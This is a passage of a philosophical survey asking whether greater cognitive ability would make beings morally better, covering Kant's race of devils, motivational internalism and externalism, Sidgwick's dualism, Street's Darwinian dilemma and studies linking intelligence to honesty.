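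A being whose reason always determined its choices would have what Kant calls a holy will. It would need no commands, and "ought" would not apply to it, because it would already want whatever was right. Humans need commands partly because we don't always know what is good, and partly because we may act on contrary principles even when we do. Our will is also subject to needs and inclinations that can conflict with reason, so a cognitive enhancement that left those unchanged would not make it holy.

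Kant also does not expect intelligence to improve moral judgement much. He says that he needs no "well-informed shrewdness" to know how to make his will good, and that moral concepts are as present in the most ordinary human reason as in the most speculative. Intelligence plainly improves skill, which can serve any goal. A doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing him are equally good as instructions if they work. Kant complains that parents are so anxious for their children to learn many skills that they commonly neglect to teach them which goals are worth having.

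Kant, unlike Hume, does give some support to the claim about greater minds, because he holds that the moral law applies to every rational being. Any being with practical reason therefore has a motive for acting well that does not depend on its other desires. Kant thinks that even the worst scoundrel, if he is used to reasoning, wishes he were honest and kind when someone shows him examples of these qualities, though his inclinations prevent him from changing. Psychopathy may be a counterexample. But Kant does not explain how reason provides this motive. He argues that we must think of ourselves as free when we act, and then says that human reason is entirely incapable of explaining how pure reason could move us to act.

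### The intelligent devils

Ten years later, in *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his essay on peace, Kant wrote a passage that seems unlike his earlier work. He says that even a race of devils could solve the problem of organising a state, provided they were intelligent. Each devil needs laws to protect him but secretly wants to exempt himself from them. They need a constitution that sets their selfish aims against one another, so that in public they behave as if they had no bad intentions. A person in such a state has to be a good citizen even if he is not morally good.

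The *Groundwork* claims only that reason by itself can move rational beings to do right, not that it always will, so intelligent beings could still remain devils. The devils found their state with the same kind of intelligence that the poisoner has, using it to find means to what they already want, which is their own safety. They obey the law out of self-interest, just as Kant's prudent merchant charges a child the same price as anyone else because honesty is good for business.

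William Clohesy thinks the devils could have this kind of intelligence and no other, and supposes that a patient lawgiver would have to design their constitution for them. In *Would devils be devils with theoretical reason alone under a Kantian account?* (2025), Gehad Marcon Bark objects that creatures that could only calculate how to satisfy the needs nature gave them would behave almost like machines, and would be neither evil nor accountable. Bark argues that real devils must be able to choose their own ends, and that they systematically choose self-interest. Buchanan's definition of a person has a similar consequence, because it requires practical rationality and accountability. A being that could only calculate, however powerfully, would not be a person, so it could not be a post-person either.

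Bark also points out that Clohesy's devils would break the law whenever they had the slightest chance of getting away with it, so enforcement would have to be almost perfect. This problem matters more if one devil is far cleverer than the rest, because Kant's solution relies on the devils checking one another. A devil whom the others could neither catch nor restrain would have little reason to obey. Kant's argument therefore offers little reassurance about a selfish superior, though it offers some about a society of selfish equals.

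### Smith's three claims

In the twentieth century, philosophers turned the quarrel between Hume and Kant into a more precise one about moral judgement. The paper *Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution* defines the two sides in terms of judgements about reasons and oughts in general. Motivational internalists hold that, necessarily, anyone who makes a genuine judgement of this kind is motivated to act accordingly. Motivational externalists hold that someone can make such a judgement without being motivated at all. Externalists can accept that moral judgements usually motivate people, but they think this is because most people also want to be moral.

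Internalism has an obvious attraction. Christine Korsgaard notes in *Kant's Analysis of Obligation* that most of us believe the rightness of an action is a reason to do it. It would be strange to understand fully why an action was right without seeing that as any reason to do it.

Michael Smith explained in *The Moral Problem* (1994) why the dispute is so hard to settle. Each of the following claims is plausible, and together they seem inconsistent:

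1. Moral judgements are beliefs about matters of fact.
2. Moral judgements motivate the people who make them.
3. Beliefs alone do not motivate. Motivation also takes a desire, and someone could have the belief without the desire.

Suppose a man judges that he ought to give money to famine relief. By the first claim, this judgement is a belief, and by the third, it can't move him unless he also has a suitable desire, which he might lack. Yet by the second claim, his judgement moves him.

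Noncognitivists reject the first claim. They think that a moral judgement expresses something like approval or a desire, so anyone who makes one is already motivated. This explains why moral judgements motivate, but it makes it harder to explain how greater cognitive capacity would improve them, because there may be no moral facts for a greater intellect to discover. Externalists reject the second claim. They can easily say that a more intelligent being would discover more moral facts, but they need some further reason to expect it to care about them. Kantians usually reject the third claim, as does John McDowell. Smith himself kept all three by restating the second.

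### The amoralist

An amoralist makes sincere moral judgements but is not moved by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes this puzzling figure as someone apparently rational and strong-willed who seems to judge an action wrong yet remains utterly indifferent. According to *Motivação moral* (2022), a Portuguese survey of the debate, externalists assert that an amoralist is possible when they deny that moral judgements imply motivation.

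David Brink argued in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) that we can imagine an amoralist, who asks why he should care about morality, and that we should take him seriously. Telling him that he can't be talking about morality because he doesn't care about it does not answer his question. Internalists reply that he uses moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. When he calls stealing wrong, he means that other people call it wrong. Smith compares him to someone blind from birth who can apply colour words reliably with the help of a machine. We may doubt that she fully grasps what "red" means, and the amoralist's reliable use of "wrong" may likewise not show that he has the concept.

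The inverted-commas reply works less well for an amoralist with opinions of his own. A retired judge, for example, might be the only person in his town who thinks that eating meat is wrong. He has good arguments for this view and corrects other people's mistakes about it, yet he still eats meat. When he calls eating meat wrong, he can't be reporting what his neighbours call wrong, because they all think it is fine.

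Sigrún Svavarsdóttir offered a more ordinary case in "Moral Cognitivism and Motivation" (1999). Virginia has risked her social position to help a politically persecuted stranger. She meets Patrick, who could help another such stranger at no apparent risk, and tells him he is morally obliged to. Patrick readily agrees but says he can't be bothered. He explains that he just doesn't care to concern himself with such things, and that the burden of helping isn't the problem. He shows no regret afterwards.

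Patrick may be lying, depressed or confused. Svavarsdóttir argues that he may also mean exactly what he says, and that anyone trying to explain his behaviour should consider this possibility too. Internalists rule it out before looking at him, so she thinks the burden of proof is on them. R. Jay Wallace (2001) called her case against internalism powerful, while describing the view she attacks as widely held. Placing the burden of proof on internalists doesn't refute them, and they can reply that she assumes what she should show when she has Patrick agree with Virginia's moral assessment. But they then have to explain what Patrick has failed to understand, and nothing he says in the conversation suggests an answer.

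If someone like Patrick could exist, better judgement doesn't necessarily bring motivation, though it might usually. His indifference also need not come from stupidity, because Virginia could not change it by explaining anything more clearly.

### Motivated or practically irrational

Smith agreed that depression, exhaustion and weakness of will can leave people with no motivation to do what they judge they ought to do. He therefore defended a conditional internalism, on which someone who judges an action right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational.

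He supported this with an account of such judgements. Roughly, to judge that I ought to do something is to believe that I would want myself to do it if I were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, knows all the relevant facts and has desires that fit together coherently. (Smith also thought that fully rational people would converge on the same desires, as he held they must if there are to be moral facts.) If I don't want to help a stranger but believe I would want to if I were fully rational, my attitudes conflict by my own standards. In a rational person, the tendency towards coherence will produce the missing desire. Belief and desire remain separate states, as Hume said, but a belief can give rise to a new desire.

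On Smith's view, the accountant who feels no pull to report the fraud is practically irrational, if he really judges that he should report it. His colleague meets Smith's requirement because she has some motivation to report it. But meeting the requirement doesn't ensure that she will act, because her motivation may be much too weak to get her to post a letter.

Conditional internalism holds that a practically rational being will be moved by its moral judgements. It supports the view that enhanced beings would be better motivated only if greater intelligence makes them more practically rational. But practical rationality, in Smith's sense, is the tendency to want what one believes one has reason to do, which is a different ability from solving problems. A mathematician with severe depression might spend the morning on a difficult proof and have no desire to telephone her sick brother, though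 she knows she ought to. A drug that doubled her mathematical ability would help her finish the proof sooner, whereas treating her depression might lead her to call him.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she is practically rational on 70% of the occasions when she judges that she ought to do something. Smith's requirement then guarantees that she has some motivation to do it on at least those occasions. If an enhancement raised the accuracy of her moral judgements from 80% to 99% but left her practical rationality unchanged, the guarantee would still cover only 70% of occasions. If it raised her practical rationality but left her judgement unchanged, she would be more strongly moved to do the right thing in most cases, and also to do the wrong thing whenever she was mistaken.

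So conditional internalism supports the claim about greater minds only if the enhancement raises practical rationality. It might do so, since better attention or planning could help some people to want and do what they already think they should. But noticing a conflict between one's judgement and one's desires is not enough, as the mathematician has already noticed hers. Defining a greater mind as one with more practical rationality would settle no more than Rakić's definition does.

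### Whether the desire to be moral is a fetish

Smith also had a direct argument against externalism. In his example, someone plans to vote for one party because she thinks it right. A friend persuades her that she has made a fundamental moral mistake and should vote for the other. If she is good and strong-willed, her motivation will change along with her judgement. An internalist can explain this easily. An externalist, according to Smith, has to suppose that she had a standing desire to do whatever was right, and that she now wants to vote for the second party to satisfy it.

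Smith thinks this misdescribes good people. They care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their children and friends, not merely because doing so is right. Someone whose only basic moral concern was to do the right thing, whatever it might turn out to be, would have a moral fetish. He compares this with Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. Williams says that if the man saves his wife because she is his wife and because morality permits it in such situations, he has had "one thought too many".

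Brink and Svavarsdóttir answered that externalists can allow a good person to have other concerns besides the desire to be moral. That desire can exist alongside her love for her children, and it may have little influence on her until she doubts whether something is right. Svavarsdóttir also denied that whatever she comes to care about because of it must remain a mere means of being moral. This seems a good reply. Someone might read an argument against factory farming and give up bacon because she has concluded that eating it is wrong. Two years later, her desire to do right might have led her to care about the pigs themselves, and that does not seem fetishistic.

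On the externalist view, a being that wanted to do right and had better moral judgement than ours would keep improving its conduct as it discovered its mistakes. But it would need that desire to begin with, and learning more about what is right would not give a being like Patrick that desire.

### Williams and Korsgaard on reasons

Even if Patrick makes no mistake about morality, he might be mistaken about his reasons. Whether he is belongs to a separate debate, though the two debates have confusingly similar names. Sarah Sawyer (2014), in *Minds and Morals*, distinguishes the dispute about how moral judgements are connected to motivation from the dispute about how a person's reasons are connected to the motives they already have.

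In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), Williams argued that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from their existing motivations. He counted loyalties, projects and emotional reactions as motivations, as well as desires. Deliberation can correct mistaken beliefs, so a man who wants a gin and tonic, and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin, has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. Deliberating can also involve imagining what an action would really be like, which can change what someone wants.

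Williams takes his main example from Henry James, whose character Owen Wingrave is told by his family that he has a reason to join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of clear thinking would lead him from what he cares about to enlisting. Williams concludes that Owen has no reason to enlist. He argues that a reason must be something that could explain why a person acted, and that Owen could acquire a motive to enlist by deliberating correctly only if the deliberation started from something that already moved him.

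On this view we can call Patrick callous, but if nothing he cares about would lead him to help, we can't accuse him of ignoring a reason to help. A much more intelligent being would be better at finding the reasons it had. If it took even a slight interest in other people, careful thought and imagination might lead it to treat them far better than we would expect. If it took no interest in them, thinking harder might not give it any reason to treat them well.

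Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, replied that arguments of this kind have the order wrong. She separates two doubts about whether reason alone can guide action. Content scepticism is the doubt that pure reason yields any principles telling us what to do. Motivational scepticism is the doubt that such principles could move us. She accepts that a genuine reason must be capable of motivating a rational person, but points out that people are not always rational. A man who wants to recover, and knows that his medicine will cure him, may leave it untouched because of grief or rage. We think he still has a reason to take it, but something is preventing him from responding to that reason.

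The same could be true of Patrick. To show otherwise, a follower of Hume would have to argue about what principles of pure practical reason there are, and show that Patrick violates none of them. If such principles exist, the capacity to respond to them might be part of being a rational agent, and Williams could not assume that this capacity was missing from Patrick's motivations. Korsgaard concludes that scepticism about practical reason can't rest on motivational considerations alone.

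This argument removes an objection to Kant but doesn't prove him right, because someone still has to produce the principles. If they exist and Patrick can grasp them, his indifference is a failure of rationality. But the man who doesn't take his medicine is already intelligent enough to see that he should, and a cleverer being could fail in the same way.

### McDowell on seeing what matters

McDowell rejects Smith's third claim for a particular kind of belief. In papers from the late 1970s, including "Virtue and Reason" (1979), he argued that a virtuous person's view of a situation can be enough to explain what she does, without a separate desire. For example, two people at a party might notice a shy guest who has been standing alone for half an hour. One sees that she should go over and talk to him, and does. The other could describe the scene just as accurately but sees no reason to do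 anything.

According to McDowell, the second person doesn't fully share the first one's view of the situation. Seeing the guest's loneliness as a reason to act takes a sensibility that a person acquires through upbringing, much as Aristotle thought. Someone who lacks this sensibility may not be able to reason his way to it from facts that everyone accepts. In "Might There Be External Reasons?" (1995), a reply to Williams, McDowell suggested that such a person might come to see his reasons through something more like conversion than deliberation, and might still be seeing them correctly.

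On McDowell's account, the fullest kind of moral judgement brings motivation, but it is harder to acquire. However intelligent a being is, it might lack such judgement if nobody had brought it up to notice and care about the right things. The account has trouble explaining weakness of will. The accountant seems to see clearly that she should post the letter. McDowell has to say that fear clouds her view, which sounds more like something his theory requires than something one would notice about her.

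Connie Rosati (2016), in *Notes to Moral Motivation*, mentions a classification by Timothy Schroeder and colleagues that puts Korsgaard, McDowell and Smith near a "cognitivist" position and Williams near an "instrumentalist" one. Unlike McDowell, Smith accepts Hume's separation of belief and desire, but both hold that a moral belief can lead to motivation without drawing on a desire the agent already had. They disagree about what else the agent needs to be motivated, and so about what a much more intelligent being might lack.

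| View | What moral motivation requires | What this implies about a much more intelligent being |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | A passion, such as benevolence | It would serve its passions more effectively, whether they were kind or cruel. |
| Kant | Practical reason, which inclinations can defeat | If it had practical reason it could act rightly, but with greater skill alone it might be a more effective devil. |
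| Brink and Svavarsdóttir | A desire in addition to the judgement, such as the desire to be moral | It could judge perfectly and not care. |
| Smith | Practical rationality | Its moral judgements would move it more reliably only if it was also more practically rational. |
| Williams (on reasons) | Existing motivations from which deliberation can start | It would find more of its reasons, but might have none to treat us well. |
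| Korsgaard | The capacity to respond to principles of pure practical reason, if there are any | It would be irrational if such principles did not move it, however clever it was. |
| McDowell | A sensibility that upbringing has formed | It might reason brilliantly and not see what a kind person sees. |

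## Whether better reasoners would agree about morality

A being with no motive to act well might still know what acting well requires. This is easier to believe if careful reasoners tend towards the same moral conclusions, because a better reasoner should then get closer to them than we have. If careful reasoners don't converge, a being that reasons far better than we do might make no mistake and still reach conclusions we would find monstrous.

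### Sidgwick's dualism

Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher, found such a disagreement within his own thinking. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he looked for principles that still seem self-evident after careful reflection. He found most common-sense rules, such as the duty to keep promises, too vague and full of exceptions to qualify. Two rival principles remained. According to universal benevolence, one individual's good matters no more, from the point of view of the universe, than anyone else's. According to rational egoism, each person has reason to pursue only their own good. Sidgwick couldn't dismiss egoism because he thought the distinction between one person and another was real and fundamental.

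The principles conflict when, for example, a man could save ten strangers by giving up his life. Sidgwick found no way to rank them and called this the "dualism of the practical reason". Skorupski, in *Three Methods and a Dualism*, writes that we are still uncertain how morality, self-interest and an impartial theory of the good are related.

Sidgwick also explained why a careful egoist can't be argued out of his view. An egoist who says that his happiness is simply good, so that everybody has reason to promote it, has to explain why other people's happiness isn't good too. But he can say that his happiness is the right aim for him, and that yours is the right aim for you. This position is consistent, so a cleverer person would find no contradiction in it. If Sidgwick was right, a much better reasoner would understand both principles perfectly and still be unable to choose between them.

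### The escalator of reason

Peter Singer, a utilitarian (someone who thinks we should produce the most well-being overall), was more hopeful. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he compares reasoning to an escalator. We can choose whether to step on, but not where it takes us. He tells how Thomas Hobbes opened a copy of Euclid at a theorem he thought impossible and followed the proof back until it convinced him. Singer thinks moral reasoning can carry people in the same way, roughly as follows:

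1. A man who wants more than his share has to give the rest of his group a reason they could accept. "Because I want it" won't do, but "because I did most of the hunting" might.
2. That reason applies to anyone who did most of the hunting, so next week it may count against him.
3. By arguing like this, people learn to treat their own interests as one set among many.
4. They can then notice that their group is also one among many, and ask why its members should count for more than outsiders.
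5. If they find no good answer, they extend their concern to all humans, and eventually to every animal that can suffer.

People begin with concern for their relatives and partners because of evolution, and reasoning then widens that concern. The argument is weakest at step 4, because someone can consistently hold that every group should favour its own members, just as Sidgwick's egoist holds that everyone should favour themselves. Consistency can also make people worse. A farmer who decides that strangers and pigs don't differ in any important way might start treating strangers worse instead of treating pigs better.

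### An evolutionary argument against egoism

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) later argued in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that Sidgwick's dualism can be resolved in favour of impartiality, and they developed the argument in a 2014 book. They use a debunking argument, which undermines a belief by showing that people hold it for reasons unconnected with its truth. They propose trusting a moral intuition if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers independently agree, and if neither evolution nor any other process unconnected with truth plausibly explains it.

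They think egoism fails the last of these tests, because natural selection favoured creatures that looked after themselves and their families. Universal benevolence passes, because selection would not have favoured equal concern for distant strangers. Evolved creatures can still grasp it because evolution gave us a general capacity to reason, which was useful for other things, and people can use that capacity to discover truths with no survival value, as they do in advanced mathematics.

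The first of two serious problems with this is that evolution may not explain egoism. Crisp (2025) argues in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that evolution should favour a mixture of concern for oneself and for one's relatives, rather than pure egoism or pure impartiality. Kahane (2014) argues in *Evolution and Impartiality* that a pure egoist would probably have done badly in the small communities where our ancestors lived. Evolution might therefore better explain why most people reject egoism.

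Kahane mainly objects that the argument would also undermine the belief that suffering is bad. Universal benevolence requires us to give everyone's good equal weight, but doesn't specify what is good for anyone. Evolution explains the belief that pain is bad at least as well as it explains any other evaluative belief, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. So a reasoner who discarded every belief that evolution explains might keep the principle of benevolence but not know what would benefit anyone.

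De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if every theory of well-being is open to debunking, none has an advantage over the others. Kahane compares this with cult members who disagree about why their leader is great. If they learn that they all believe in his greatness only because someone brainwashed them, they shouldn't go back to arguing about which of his qualities is best.

They could also say that careful reflection independently confirms that pain is bad. This is plausible, but many people would say the same about the belief that parents should favour their own children. Sidgwick thought it was certainly not self-evident that we owe more to our children than to others whose happiness equally depends on us, but Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would disagree. The argument therefore favours neither belief unless we already have another reason to trust our intuitions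 about pain more than those about partiality.

Crisp once defended something like Sidgwick's dualism but has moved towards benevolence. He imagines visiting two planets. On one, rational beings are willing to let value go to waste for no reason. On the other, they give no weight to whether a benefit goes to them or to someone else. He finds the rationality of the wasteful beings more doubtful. He also thinks that egoism depends on a self that persists over time, and that such a self may not exist. These are better reasons than the evolutionary one, but they come from Crisp's changed impression of what seems rational, and another careful philosopher could keep the old one.

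### Moral truth as what ideal reasoners would agree on

Some philosophers define moral truth partly in terms of agreement. According to Roderick Firth's "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), to call an act right is roughly to say that any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine all of them at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise "normal".

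A more intelligent being would presumably come closer than we do to knowing every fact. But Firth's definition also requires the observer to be disinterested, which excludes egoists, and normal, which presumably means normal for a human. An immensely intelligent being with no human emotions might not qualify, in which case we could conclude nothing from its disapproval of us.

Michael Smith's view is that moral facts depend on fully rational people converging on the same desires, and it includes no requirement of normality. His evidence that they would converge is that moral argument tends to produce agreement. For example, people once disagreed deeply about slavery, workers' rights and democracy, and argument helped many of them agree.

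That is some evidence about humans, but humans share a great deal before they argue. An abolitionist could describe a mother sold away from her children and expect listeners to understand what was wrong, because nearly everyone loved their family, feared pain and hated humiliation. The success of such appeals gives little reason to expect agreement from beings who share none of these feelings.

Derek Parfit hoped that moral theories would converge, and thought that followers of Kant and Sidgwick were "climbing the same mountain" by different routes. In an essay on Parfit in the London Review of Books, Allan Gibbard says that both are still far from the summit, and that a mature ethics might take generations to work out. Not everyone sympathetic to Parfit has joined him. A review of *The Point of View of the Universe* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer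 defend act utilitarianism, which has no place in the theory Parfit thought the others would converge on. Crisp says that agreement between the main theories looks as distant now as it did a century ago.

### Whether reasoning drove moral progress

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker uses Singer's escalator to explain history. He argues that violence has declined over the centuries and that reasoning is one of the causes. Part of his evidence is the Flynn effect, a rise in average IQ scores of about three points per decade during the twentieth century. The gains were largest on tests of abstract reasoning, such as finding the rule behind a pattern of shapes, and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic. Pinker suggests that people who are used to thinking abstractly find it easier to step outside their own point of view, and that this "moral Flynn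 effect" helped bring about the rights movements of the later twentieth century.

The timing fits those movements better than it fits abolition. Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, about seventy years before anyone devised an IQ test. Pinker attributes earlier reforms partly to printing and literacy, which could have improved people's reasoning but could also have changed their sympathies by letting them read about other people's lives. Scores also rose during the first half of the twentieth century, when two world wars were fought. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) dispute that war has declined, arguing that the largest wars are so rare that a few peaceful decades can't establish a trend.

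The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in her 2014 lecture "Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress" that power biases the moral thinking of those who have it. In the case of abolition, she argues, overcoming this bias took petitions, boycotts and resistance by enslaved people as well as arguments. Her account fits the fact that slavery had able defenders, including Aristotle, who invented formal logic and argued that some people were slaves by nature.

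Reasoning probably did help, because defenders of slavery relied on false factual claims and on principles that they applied inconsistently. But we can't tell from the history how much of the change came from better reasoning and how much from wider sympathy or shifts in power. We also can't tell whether the changes brought people closer to a moral truth unless we have some independent way of knowing what that truth is. Most of us are sure that abolition was an improvement, but we are judging it by the values that prevailed.

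### Street's Darwinian dilemma

De Lazari-Radek and Singer wanted evolution to discredit some values and leave others standing. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses evolution against a whole family of views. Her target is realism, the view that some truths about value hold independently of what anyone values, even after reflection. Her argument goes roughly like this:

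1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. A realist must say either that this influence had nothing to do with the independent truths about value, or that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp them.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, our values match those truths only by an extraordinary coincidence.
4. If the realist says that selection favoured ancestors who grasped them, the realist is offering a scientific explanation, and a better one is available.
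5. So realism leads either to scepticism about nearly all our values or to bad science.

Street supports premise 1 with widespread judgements that natural selection would lead us to expect, such as that we should help our children before strangers and return favours. She accepts that selection influenced these judgements only indirectly, by shaping simpler tendencies like a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it. If we had evolved like lions, males might often feel that the situation called for killing another male's offspring, and our morality would probably be very different.

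In step 4, Street prefers the explanation that our values helped our ancestors respond to circumstances in useful ways. A reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and the feeling that a favour should be returned leads someone to cooperate. Neither has to be true to be useful. Street thinks this explanation is simpler, clearer and more informative than saying that our ancestors perceived moral truths.

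The part of Street's argument that matters most for greater minds is her reply to people who trust reflection to correct evolution's influence on our values. She compares that influence to wind and tides pushing a boat bound for Bermuda. Her critic says that a compass and some steering would put the boat back on course. Street answers that moral reflection always assesses some of our values by means of others, so if the values we began with were badly wrong, the ones we used to correct them were too. In that case, a greater intellect would reflect faster and more thoroughly, but it would still be relying on the same mistaken values.

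Realists have answered both halves of the dilemma. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the main objections to the idea that evolution tracked moral truths all fail. As Kahane explains Skarsaune's argument in *Darwin and moral realism* (2011), if pain really is bad, evolution gave us a true belief when it made us think so, even though it was selecting for survival and not for truth. If pain isn't bad, our values are badly mistaken, but realism always allowed for that.

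Skarsaune's reply shows that a realist's position can be consistent, but it doesn't give someone who already doubts our starting values any reason to trust them. Intelligent lions could say that if killing another male's cubs really is right, then evolution gave them true beliefs too. Their reasoning would have the same form as ours, and at most one side could be correct.

### Caligula and the man indifferent to Tuesdays

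Street's own view is a form of constructivism. She holds that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's values, together with the facts. People can be wrong about their reasons if they overlook a fact or fail to see what their values imply. But two people with different values could both be right about their different reasons.

Critics reject Street's view because they think it has absurd consequences. Gibbard describes a Caligula whose values are perfectly coherent and who wants above all to make other people suffer. Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pleasure and pain, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight discomfort on any other day, though he knows the agony will hurt just as much. On Street's view, this Caligula has reason to torture people, and Parfit's man has reason to choose the agony.

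Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) accepts these consequences. She thinks such people seem irrational mainly because we don't imagine them in enough detail. Suppose that every Tuesday the man becomes as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk walking over hot coals. He would feel the pain but wouldn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so it wouldn't be foolish to book his operations for that day.

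Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that this is no longer Parfit's example, since the man is avoiding suffering like anyone else. Chappell proposes a test in which the man must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, during which he will wrongly believe that it is Wednesday and so won't become detached. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as he did in Parfit's example.

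Chappell's reply restores the intuition that this man is irrational, but it doesn't identify an error in his reasoning. The man has no false belief about his choice, and his preferences are consistent. A realist can say that he fails to see a reason that plainly exists, although Street would answer that only people who share our concern for Tuesdays find it plain. Who is right depends on whether rationality includes caring about the right things or only reasoning well about the things one cares about.

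Kantians hope to show that Caligula's values are inconsistent after all. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must value their own capacity to choose what to pursue, and must therefore value the same capacity in others. If she is right, Caligula contradicts himself each time he tortures someone, and a cleverer Caligula would be more likely to notice. But he could apparently reply, as Sidgwick's egoist did, that he values his own capacity because it is his, and expects his victims to value theirs.

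Critics of the Caligula example might point out that nobody quite like him exists. Parfit thought that merely possible disagreement between ideal reasoners would challenge our moral beliefs much less than real disagreement. Chappell objects in *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) that Parfit only asserts this, and asks what new evidence a view gains from having actual supporters. In any case, anyone predicting how enhanced or artificial minds would judge can't ignore merely possible minds, since the minds in question don't exist yet.

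### Why perfect reasoning can leave people disagreeing

Evidence can bring people to agree on a question of fact, even when they start far apart, without bringing them to agree about what matters. In an invented example, Anna and Ben each have one dose of medicine and must decide whether to keep it or give it to a stranger. Keeping it would give its owner 10 extra days of health. Anna thinks the stranger would gain 8 days, and Ben thinks 30. Anna counts the stranger's days as equal to her own, while Ben counts each of them as half of one of his. They then read a good medical study and learn that the stranger would gain 15 days.

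| | Value of giving before the study | Verdict | Value of giving after the study | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (full weight) | 1 × 8 = 8 | Keep | 1 × 15 = 15 | Give |
| Ben (half weight) | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | Give | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | Keep |

Both of them now have the facts right and have changed their minds, but they still disagree. Someone will favour giving if they give the stranger's good a weight of more than 10 ÷ 15, or about 0.67. Ben could not learn from further medical studies whether his weight of 0.5 is too low. His preferences are also consistent, because adding up weighted benefits produces an orderly ranking of options, whatever the weights are.

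Ben could still change his weight by reasoning if, for example, he also believes that arbitrary differences between people shouldn't affect what he does, and comes to think that being Ben is an arbitrary difference. But this works only because he already had a second value that conflicted with the first. Without it, he could reason indefinitely and keep his weight at 0.5.

A rational intuitionist such as Sidgwick would say that Ben could simply see that the correct weight is 1, much as he sees that 7 + 5 = 12. If people have this capacity, more intelligent beings may have it in a stronger form. But Sidgwick, who examined his intuitions as carefully as anyone, also found egoism credible. Crisp thinks philosophers who disagree with equally good philosophers should suspend judgement about who is right. A far better reasoner wouldn't have to suspend judgement because we disagreed with it, but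 it might have to if an equally good reasoner did.

### What greater cognition needs in order to improve moral judgement

Greater cognition can bring a being closer to the moral truth only if there is one. Joe Carlsmith, writing about philosophers who deny that there is, compares moral inquiry without a moral reality to making a map with no territory. Street's constructivism allows a modest kind of moral truth, since a being can be right or wrong about what its own values imply. A greater intellect should make fewer such mistakes, but on her view Caligula would become a better judge of his own reasons by discovering more thorough ways to cause suffering.

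Timothy Williamson argues in *Good as Usual* (2025) that realism about value follows from assumptions we should accept anyway. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) agrees that it is about as easy to establish as realism about other high-level properties, but adds that many realists also wanted facts that settle what to do. If there are only the facts that Williamson's argument supports, a better reasoner might learn exactly which acts are wrong and still reasonably ask whether to avoid them.

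Reasoning also has to be able to reach whatever moral truths there are, and it plainly can when a moral mistake depends on a factual one. A doctor who bleeds feverish patients to help them has good intentions but is wrong about medicine. A judge who gives harsher sentences before lunch may only need to see her own records to correct the bias. Much cruelty in history relied on false beliefs about witches, diseases or races. A more intelligent being with decent values would avoid many such errors whether or not Street is right about realism. It is much less clear that reasoning can reach basic principles, such as how much a stranger's good should count, since people who reason well have disagreed about these for as long as they have written about them.

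Finally, the being must not start too far from the truth. Reflection can correct a bad value if enough of the being's other values are good, as Ben's dislike of arbitrary differences might correct his partiality. Humans who enhanced their own minds would presumably keep most of their present values at first, so the good ones could help them correct the rest. A mind that began with Caligula's values would have no good values to correct the bad ones. As its reasoning improved, it would make its outlook more consistent, which would leave critics fewer inconsistencies to point out.

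## Intelligence, moral reasoning and conduct in studies of people

Nobody can test a post-person, but psychologists have spent a century measuring people's intelligence, moral reasoning and behaviour. People differ a good deal in all three, so if greater cognitive ability improves moral judgement or conduct, there should be some sign of it in these measurements.

### Honesty and intelligence

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested about 11,000 American schoolchildren for their *Studies in the Nature of Character* (1928–30). The children did not know that honesty was the subject. In one procedure, they took an ordinary school test and then marked their own papers with a key. The researchers had secretly copied their answers beforehand, so any changes revealed cheating. In another, the children had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, which is so difficult that a high score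 almost certainly meant peeking.

More intelligent children cheated less, with a correlation of roughly 0.3 between intelligence and honesty (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). This may not mean that intelligence made them more honest, because children who already had most of the answers right had little reason to change them, and honest children also tended to come from better-off homes. Honesty was also less of a single trait than the researchers had expected. Children's results on any two tests of honesty correlated at only about 0.2 on average, so a child who copied answers might never keep a coin that belonged to someone else.

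In *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, Hartshorne and May compared children's moral knowledge with their behaviour. Children who knew the approved answers behaved only slightly better than those who didn't.

A study of adults avoids the problem with the answer keys, because clever people had as much to gain from lying as anyone else. Bradley Ruffle and Yossef Tobol asked 427 Israeli soldiers to roll a die in private and report the number, and let them leave half an hour earlier for every point they reported. The researchers couldn't identify individual liars, but honest reports average 3.5, so they could tell which kinds of soldier were exaggerating. Soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance tests exaggerated less. In a version with civilians, the researchers also asked about factors such as income, religion and the importance of honesty. The Independent reported that, among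 all these factors, performance on a quick intelligence test stood out as a predictor of lying.

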